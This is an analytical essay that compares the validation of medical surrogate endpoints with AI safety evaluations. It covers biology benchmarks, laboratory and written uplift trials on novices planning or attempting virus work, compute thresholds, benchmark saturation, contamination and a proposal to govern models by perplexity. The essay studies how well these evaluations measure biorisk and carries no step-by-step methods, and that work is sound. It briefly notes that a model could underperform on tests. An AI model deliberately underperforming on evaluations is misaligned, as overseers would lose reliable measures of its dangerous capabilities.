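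There is no agreed standard for whether 0.85 is high enough. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes the rule used by the German institute that assesses new medicines. The institute calls a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72, and invalid if the upper end is no more than 0.49. Complete response is invalid by this rule, and disease-free survival just misses being highly reliable because its interval starts at 0.67. Weir and Taylor doubt that the same cut-off suits every situation.

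### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.85 is also hard to use, because a doctor with a new trial result can't tell directly from it whether the drug is likely to help patients. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed asking how large the effect on the surrogate must be before we can predict any effect on the true endpoint.

Suppose we fit a line to past trials, and the predicted effect on the outcome is half the effect on the surrogate. Positive numbers are benefits. The past trials did not lie exactly on the line, so the prediction for a new trial has a 95% margin of 0.10 either way.

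| Effect on the surrogate | Predicted effect on the outcome | 95% prediction range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

A drug with a surrogate effect of 0.10 will probably help patients, but the predicted range includes harm. The bottom of the range is 0.5 × (surrogate effect) − 0.10, which is above zero only when the surrogate effect exceeds 0.20, the surrogate threshold effect.

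The threshold depends heavily on the margin. If the past trials had been more scattered and the margin were 0.30, the threshold would be 0.60. If no drug had ever moved the surrogate by more than 0.40, the surrogate would also be useless for showing benefit, however significant the correlation across past trials. A reader who looked only at R² could easily miss this.

A new trial also measures the surrogate effect with some error. If it finds an effect of 0.25 with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.35, the true effect may be below the 0.20 threshold, so a cautious reader would want the whole interval to lie above it. In real data, the margin usually also widens for effects unlike those in past trials. Passing the threshold supports only the conclusion that there is some benefit. At a surrogate effect of 0.21, the predicted benefit could be as small as 0.005.

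Sofeu and Rondeau explain that researchers who count deaths can make the uncertainty as small as they like by enrolling more patients. If they predict deaths from a surrogate instead, the scatter in the past trials leaves some uncertainty even in an infinitely large trial, unless R² is exactly 1.

### HIV viral load and kidney function

The best-known success is in HIV. Regulators approved the first AIDS drugs because the drugs raised patients' counts of CD4 immune cells (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*). Researchers later learned to measure viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a patient's blood. From the mid-1990s, drug combinations could lower viral load below what tests could detect, and AIDS deaths fell steeply where people could get these drugs. By the early 2000s,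 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval.

Viral load has worked as a surrogate largely because HIV causes illness by multiplying and destroying CD4 cells. Without those cells, the patient dies of infections and cancers that a healthy immune system would control. Viral load measures something close to the cause of the disease, whereas the CD4 count measures one of its results. The main classes of HIV drugs attack the virus at different points in its life cycle, but all stop it from multiplying, so viral load captures the intended effect of each. The drugs' effects are also very large, and a fall from 100,000 copies per millilitre to fewer than 50 is more likely to outweigh side effects than a small change in cholesterol is. Viral load does not show whether a drug damages the liver or the nerves, so researchers have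 to look for such harms separately.

Taylor and colleagues describe another success, backed by strong trial-level evidence. Kidney failure can take 10 to 20 years to develop, too long for most trials, so researchers measure how quickly patients lose kidney function. They use the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. An analysis of 66 trials compared treatments' effects on the GFR slope, the yearly change in this rate, with their effects on serious kidney outcomes. For the slope over three years, R² was 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00). Slowing the loss by 0.75 units a year was associated with a 23% lower rate of kidney failure or similar events. The line relating the two effects passed close to zero, so a treatment with no effect on the slope would probably have little effect on the outcome.

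Such a strong result makes biological sense, since nobody reaches kidney failure without losing GFR. But some of the agreement comes from the definition of the outcome, which included a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to estimate GFR. The result also depends on how GFR loss is measured. Many drugs make GFR jump or drop as soon as treatment begins. When researchers used only the slope after this early change, R² fell to 0.55, although it was 0.87 with a stricter definition of kidney failure.

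### Why a surrogate may fail for a new drug class

A line fitted to past trials describes only the drugs in those trials. In the invented example, the benefit is half the effect on the surrogate. Suppose a new class of drug moves the surrogate by 0.30 but also has a side effect that worsens the true endpoint by 0.20. The line predicts a benefit of 0.15, with a range from 0.05 to 0.25, but the actual result is a loss of 0.05. The calculation was right for the old drugs, but its margin of error reflected only the differences among those drugs, and none of them had this side effect.

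Prentice expected a surrogate to work for some treatments and not others. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but it would be a poor choice for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A surrogate can also be more reliable for one drug than for another when both drugs act on it. Taylor and colleagues note that lowering LDL cholesterol predicts fewer cardiovascular deaths with statins, but seems to be less predictive with fibrates, another class of drugs that alter blood fats. Torcetrapib prompted the same worry about HDL cholesterol.

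A surrogate can also become less valid over time, even if it stays the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, an early analysis of 10 trials compared treatments' effects on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) with their effects on overall survival. It found an R² of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00), well within Germany's top category. A later analysis of 22 trials, with almost ten times as many patients, found an R² of 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* suggests that better treatments had become available for patients whose cancer had progressed, so how long they lived depended more on those treatments and less on the drug in the trial.

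So researchers ideally want evidence from the same disease, the same class of drug and the same stage of treatment. For the first drug in a new class, that evidence doesn't exist, which Taylor and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg problem". Researchers can then only ask how the surrogate might fail. MacCormick and colleagues pass on three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele: whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether something else might explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated, and whether the treatment might improve the surrogate in one group of patients while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another. If the answer to all three is "probably not", researchers can be more confident in the surrogate. But these answers are judgments about biology, and the doctors who prescribed drugs for extra heartbeats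 might well have given the same ones.

### How many surrogates in use have this support?

Taylor and colleagues cite reviews finding that more than half of drug approvals in the United States and Europe rest on surrogates. Far more surrogates are in use than have strong trial-level evidence.

*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad and colleagues, 2015) found 36 articles that had compared cancer treatments' effects on a surrogate with their effects on survival. Of the 65 correlations in these articles, 34 were low (0.7 or less), 16 were medium and 15 were high (at least 0.85). These figures rest on incomplete data, because only five of the articles had tried to include unpublished trials, and those five managed to include only about half of the eligible ones.

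A surrogate that nobody has studied doesn't appear in that count. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* (2016) started instead from 55 cancer drug approvals that the FDA had based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014. The researchers found no formal analysis of the link with survival for 14 of the 25 accelerated approvals, which are provisional, and 11 of the 30 traditional ones. The most robust kind of analysis existed for only 19 of the 55 approvals, and the correlation was high in just three of those.

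The FDA also accepted a surrogate for the first time in a given type of cancer in about a third of the roughly 194 uses counted between 1992 and 2019 in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*. Evidence from one cancer doesn't obviously carry over to another. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies across 20 cancers and found that the link between tumour shrinkage and survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by cancer type.

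*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 non-cancer surrogates from the FDA's published list. It found no meta-analysis of clinical trials for 22 of them. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses, which covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation or R², only 10 had a high one. The remaining 50 had other kinds of results, such as the slope of a line, and about half of those included a statistically significant association. Significance is a much weaker standard, because a surrogate can be significantly associated with an outcome and still predict it too imprecisely to be useful.

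The bodies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug are more sceptical than the regulators that license it, but they often have no better evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a 2025 review of selected cancer appraisals in England, found that only six of 37 proposed surrogates had a reported measure of association. In one appraisal, the case for complete response as a surrogate in lung cancer was again the patient-level argument that patients who responded lived longer.

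These surveys measure how much evidence researchers have published, so a missing analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad. Some diseases have had too few trials to analyze. But where researchers have done the analysis, they have usually found a weak or moderate relationship between the surrogate and the outcome, so assuming that the unstudied surrogates are mostly good would be optimistic.

### The case for accepting less

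US law allows accelerated approval of drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The case for this is strongest when patients are dying and have no good treatment. The first AIDS drugs reached patients on the evidence of CD4 counts, and many patients would have died waiting for a dozen trials to finish. Strictly requiring trial-level evidence would also rule out surrogates for any disease without an effective treatment, because there would be no past successes to learn from.

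The FDA considers other evidence besides trial-level correlation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, officials used to say that surrogates for traditional approval were usually supported, at a minimum, by meta-analyses of trials. More recently they have said they consider a range of sources, including evidence that the surrogate is on the causal pathway of the disease. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* warns that a surrogate suitable for one programme may not suit another, and that the decision depends partly on how the drug works. The Federation complains that companies still treat the surrogates in the table as accepted, regardless of the evidence behind them.

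Biological evidence deserves some weight. It was a large part of the reason to trust viral load, and Prentice thought researchers would usually need it alongside the statistics. But it also seemed to support suppressing extra heartbeats and raising HDL, so it can't replace trial-level evidence where researchers could get it. It's also unclear how much time surrogates save. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites an analysis that found they save relatively little in cancer trials, though the breast cancer figures suggest that in some settings they save years.

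The case is much weaker for traditional approval, which is supposed to require a surrogate known to predict a benefit, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*. That standard is hard to reconcile with the 11 traditional cancer approvals for which researchers could find no formal analysis of whether the surrogate predicted survival.

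## Whether benchmark scores predict real-world danger

There is no record of biological attacks carried out with AI's help, so researchers can't check a biology benchmark against the harm it is meant to predict, the way medical researchers check a surrogate endpoint against patient outcomes. The nearest outcome they can measure is how much AI improves people's performance on a safe task in a controlled trial.

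Without a trial like this, the case for a test rests on argument. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises test designers to explain why a given level of ability would make a particular threat more likely. It leaves experimental checks of this advice to future work.

### Why uplift is the best check available

A benchmark score reflects how well a model answers questions that experts have already written. In an uplift trial, people must work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the task themselves, which is much closer to what an attacker would have to do. Researchers also assign people at random to work with or without the model, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model.

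Expert forecasts, the obvious alternative to benchmark scores, have been inaccurate so far. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result of the laboratory trial described below. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone, and 40% with AI models as well. The actual figures were about 7% with the internet alone and 5% with the models. Superforecasters came closer, with 8% and 16%, but they also expected the models to help.

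Uplift is still a surrogate, because an attacker also needs materials, somewhere to work and a wish to kill people, and a model that makes novices better at laboratory work may change none of these. Parry and colleagues asked the same forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI models and 5% without them, so they thought a fivefold uplift would only roughly double the risk. These are guesses about the future, so they can't validate uplift the way counting strokes validates blood pressure. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

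Researchers could get closer to the true endpoint by testing whether novices can make a virus. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a "gold standard" trial in which each novice would get $50,000, a secure laboratory equipped like a garage and about three months to make a relatively harmless one. They would have to find the method and buy the equipment themselves. Even this trial would not measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

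### Expert-level scores on a virology test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and ask which of several statements about it are true. In the hardest version, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio wanted questions that people could not answer by searching online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas, according to Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

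In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti wrote that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic had set its cut-off at the experts' average, which even its older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed by May 2025.

Ho and Berg think this test is a better indicator of real danger than the other biology benchmarks developers commonly use, because it covers practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks. But a model could beat the average expert with a score of only 25%, getting three-quarters of the questions wrong. Because the scoring is strict, some of those wrong answers would be nearly right, but a novice might not be able to tell which ones.

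The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess a new AI model, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

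Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the materials but gave no instructions beyond safety training and each task's goal. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. One of those models was o3, so some of these novices had help from a model that had outscored 94% of virologists on the written test.

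The researchers chose the main outcome in advance. It was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

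The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% for a tripling. They would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

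The secondary results were more favourable to the models. The group with AI models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference was clearest in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI models and 55% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). People with AI models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with AI models reached that step.

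In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI models made a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no effect. I think the models probably gave a small benefit, because the consistent lead on intermediate steps is hard to explain otherwise. But progress through the early steps is itself a surrogate for finishing, and in this trial the lead did not last through to completion.

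### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

Trials done only on paper or on a computer have produced much larger figures. In one that Anthropic published in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times, though every participant made critical mistakes.

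Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold, so it strengthened its safeguards as a precaution.

These ratios depend heavily on the handful of people in the comparison group, who averaged 25%. If they had averaged 20%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 3.15 times, above the lower cut-off. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading scheme. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial.

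Test results also depend on the grading scheme. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists an uplift of 2.1 times from Anthropic's first report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which fell to 1.53 times after Deloitte updated its grading scheme. That change was larger than the difference in uplift between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Anthropic based its cut-offs on an analysis of the threat and applied similar ones to the written trial to be cautious, so the laboratory result can reasonably be compared with them. A fivefold uplift would have meant about 25 successes among the 77 people with AI models, but there were four. The top of the confidence interval, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 cut-off. By these measures, the mid-2025 models gave acceptably little help to beginners working alone for eight weeks, although one trial with nine successes in total is weak evidence for that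 conclusion.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). But that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI models, compared with 22.2% for experts.

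Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so these results may depend a lot on who they were. The trial's outcome was also a benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues showed that beginners can use a model's knowledge to answer test questions, but their trial can't show whether that knowledge is useful in a laboratory.

In one long virology exercise, participants scored 53% with the models and 58% without them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that the models would otherwise have helped people mainly by making it easier to find and understand that paper. The exercise is weak evidence because missing instructions and some refusals by the models also affected it, but it suggests that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

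A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the laboratory trial with the computer-based one and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Smaller laboratory studies do little to settle this. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person pilot from 2024 that found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ten-person pilot in which the group with AI tended to do better, but there were too few results to support a conclusion.

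### What a trial-level analysis would need

To validate a benchmark as statisticians validate a surrogate, researchers would plot each AI model's measured uplift against its benchmark score. If the points lay close to a line, a developer could predict a new model's uplift from its score. The developer could also work out the score above which a model would almost certainly provide some uplift, the equivalent of the surrogate threshold effect.

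Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar approach. They would fit an equation that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores, though they don't yet have the data to do so. They would then run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift is worryingly high.

Anthropic's May 2025 report comes closest, because it gives uplift and several test scores for three models.

| Model | Uplift on the written plan | Virology Capabilities Test | Long virology task | Weapons knowledge questions |
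|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | Second | Third | 18 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | Third | Second | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | First | First | 17 of 33 |

Only the long virology task ranks the three models in the same order as the uplift trial. The Virology Capabilities Test reverses the bottom two, and the knowledge questions barely separate the models. This doesn't establish that the long task is the better proxy. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a test that ranked them at random would match one time in six, and the gap in uplift between the two Sonnet models is too small to trust. Anthropic also ran the uplift trial on an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

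Other trials don't add usable points to this graph. Vaccaro and colleagues list a separate Anthropic trial with uplifts of 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but that trial used a different task, reconstructing a virus. In the trials by Hong and by Zhang, participants could switch between models, so no single benchmark score corresponds to the result. Benchmark scores are also not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* omits the 172 of 279 Virology Capabilities Test questions that include images.

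Testing more models would help, but newer models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark. If uplift also grows over time, almost any benchmark will appear to predict it, including a test of chess or French grammar. Researchers would need to compare models of a similar age and see whether those with unusually high biology scores also give unusually high uplift.

They would also have to decide how accurate the prediction must be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that uplift on a safe task should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. The German institute that assesses medicines calls a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R² is at least 0.72. A more lenient standard may be sensible when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, but a benchmark that only just passed 0.25 would leave about three-quarters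 of the variation in uplift unexplained.

Money is less of an obstacle to such trials than time and skilled staff. Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during that time. In a METR post, Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place, though each model needs enough participants to give a clear result.

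Researchers could also compare models directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a piece of AI training code, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The task didn't involve biology, and the pilot can't show total uplift because no group worked without AI. But a series of such comparisons on the same task would provide the kind of data that a trial-level analysis needs.

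### Do benchmarks overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

Benchmarks may exaggerate the danger, which would explain the gap between the written test and the laboratory. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice whose cells are dying may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues found that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. During the trial, people with AI models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them grew more confident that they would have helped.

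Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because tests built around images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

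The trial may have been too easy in some respects. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, probably in secret.

The other explanation is that trials understate the danger because they use old models and inexperienced users. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they tested were at least six months old. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Participants also could not study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker could spend months on the work and would have a strong reason to learn to use the models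 well.

Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that users lowered the models' performance. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices using AI models scored 25%. As models take over more of a task, the user's lack of skill should matter less, at least for work on a computer. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so extra practice alone may not have helped much.

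The most useful evidence comes from the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

This makes the trial a poor guide to current models, but it is good evidence that in mid-2025 an expert-level score on a written test did not mean that a model could get a beginner through the laboratory work. Bad advice was part of the reason. Each new generation of models is likely to give less of it, but the need for practical skill will probably last longer.

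Repeating the trial with newer models would help show whether the main obstacle was bad advice or a lack of hands-on skill. The advice has since improved, so far more people with AI models should now complete the core tasks if bad advice was the problem. Otherwise, the success rate should stay low. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues leaned towards a low success rate. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

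## How a useful proxy stops being useful

Even if researchers showed that a benchmark predicted uplift, they would have to keep checking that it still did. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival went from an excellent surrogate to a mediocre one as later treatments improved, even though its definition stayed the same. AI models change faster than cancer treatments, and developers have some control over the scores, so a proxy test can stop predicting a dangerous ability within a year or two.

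### Training compute and the 10^26 line

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so governments have used compute to decide which models need attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25.

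Compute has advantages as a proxy. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists. The amount doesn't depend on elicitation, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test.

But a fixed line only works if a given amount of compute produces about the same ability every year, and developers keep finding methods that get more ability from the same compute. If efficiency triples annually, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026. An equally capable model would then fall below both the Californian and the European lines.

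Something like this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figures were well below what outsiders had assumed, and they include the later stages of training, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. California's threshold may therefore still catch the most powerful model of the year while missing others that are far more capable than anything available when Biden signed the order.

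A company that has trained one model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer under California's law. But it only has to publish a report with a new release if the model is a frontier model, so it could release a very capable model below the threshold without a report. The law allows for some drift by requiring a state agency to review the definition every year from 2027. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cover weak models from less skilled developers, who need more compute to reach the same ability.

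Many proposed international agreements rely on inspectors monitoring large computing clusters. The forum post raises the larger worry that if a frontier model needs less compute than people thought, a developer could train one on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

### Saturation and METR's time horizons

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and another solves 98, either might be much better than the other at harder tasks.

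A proxy can stop being useful within months. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts managed with internet access. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers had implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models. Once a model scores high, its developer needs some other argument that it is safe, even though the score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

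METR tried to delay saturation by using tasks of very different lengths. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on each task and have a model attempt the same tasks. The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails more often as they get longer. The researchers fit a curve to these results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon.

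The estimate is reliable only if the suite includes both tasks that the model completes more than half the time and tasks that it completes less than half the time. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and a new model completes 70% of them. Its time horizon must be more than 16 hours, but researchers can't tell from these results whether it is 24 hours or 100. By April 2026, Lee was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart of these horizons might soon be obsolete.

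In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with harder tasks. The best public models now had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing people on tasks that long would be very expensive, and the results might be out of date by the time they finished.

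On coding and optimisation tasks, models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. METR has therefore added work that requires more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and another in which models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

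These exercises are far from saturated, but no program can mark the first kind, and the result depends on what a few experts consider useful. Developers also have to choose between automated tests and people's opinions, and Anthropic surveyed its own staff after models saturated its automated tests. A test that relies on opinion can stay informative for longer, but developers will find it harder to set a cut-off in advance.

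### Contaminated questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. It contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and then automatic checks test whether the repair works. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after human reviewers screened out problems that seemed unfair.

In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two reasons on its page about the benchmark: models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

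Researchers call the first problem contamination. The software projects are public, so a model's training data may include both the fault and the official repair, and the model may reproduce that repair instead of working one out. The second problem is that a fault can often be repaired in several ways, but the checks may fit only the official repair. They may then require a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

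Either problem can distort a score, and together they can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose 50 of the 500 problems have checks that accept only the official repair. A model that can solve every problem but has never seen any of them passes 450, or 90%. A weaker model can solve only 405 of the other 450, but it remembers the official repairs for the 50 with faulty checks, so it passes 455, or 91%.

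Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so on a test of dangerous capability it tends to cause false alarms. Faulty marking is more worrying because it hides what a model can do. If a developer had set a cut-off of 95% on the test in this example, no model could have reached it without remembering some of the answers.

Keeping the questions private reduces contamination, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends building test sets that resist leaks. But outsiders can't check how a private test is marked. Contamination is also hard to eliminate, and it affected a benchmark of software exploits that OpenAI used on its model Astra.

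### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on anyone writing good questions. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. To see how well it has learned, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then calculate:

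Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each token)

N is the number of tokens. Log-perplexity is also called the pretraining loss, and a lower value means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

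In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that most of what AI models can do comes from learning to predict text, so developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

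Pachocki also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, measured on a private sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when it reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

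Perplexity is attractive for safety purposes because it doesn't require anyone to guess which ability will turn out to be dangerous. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only risks their designers had specified in advance. Perplexity is also available as soon as pretraining ends, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

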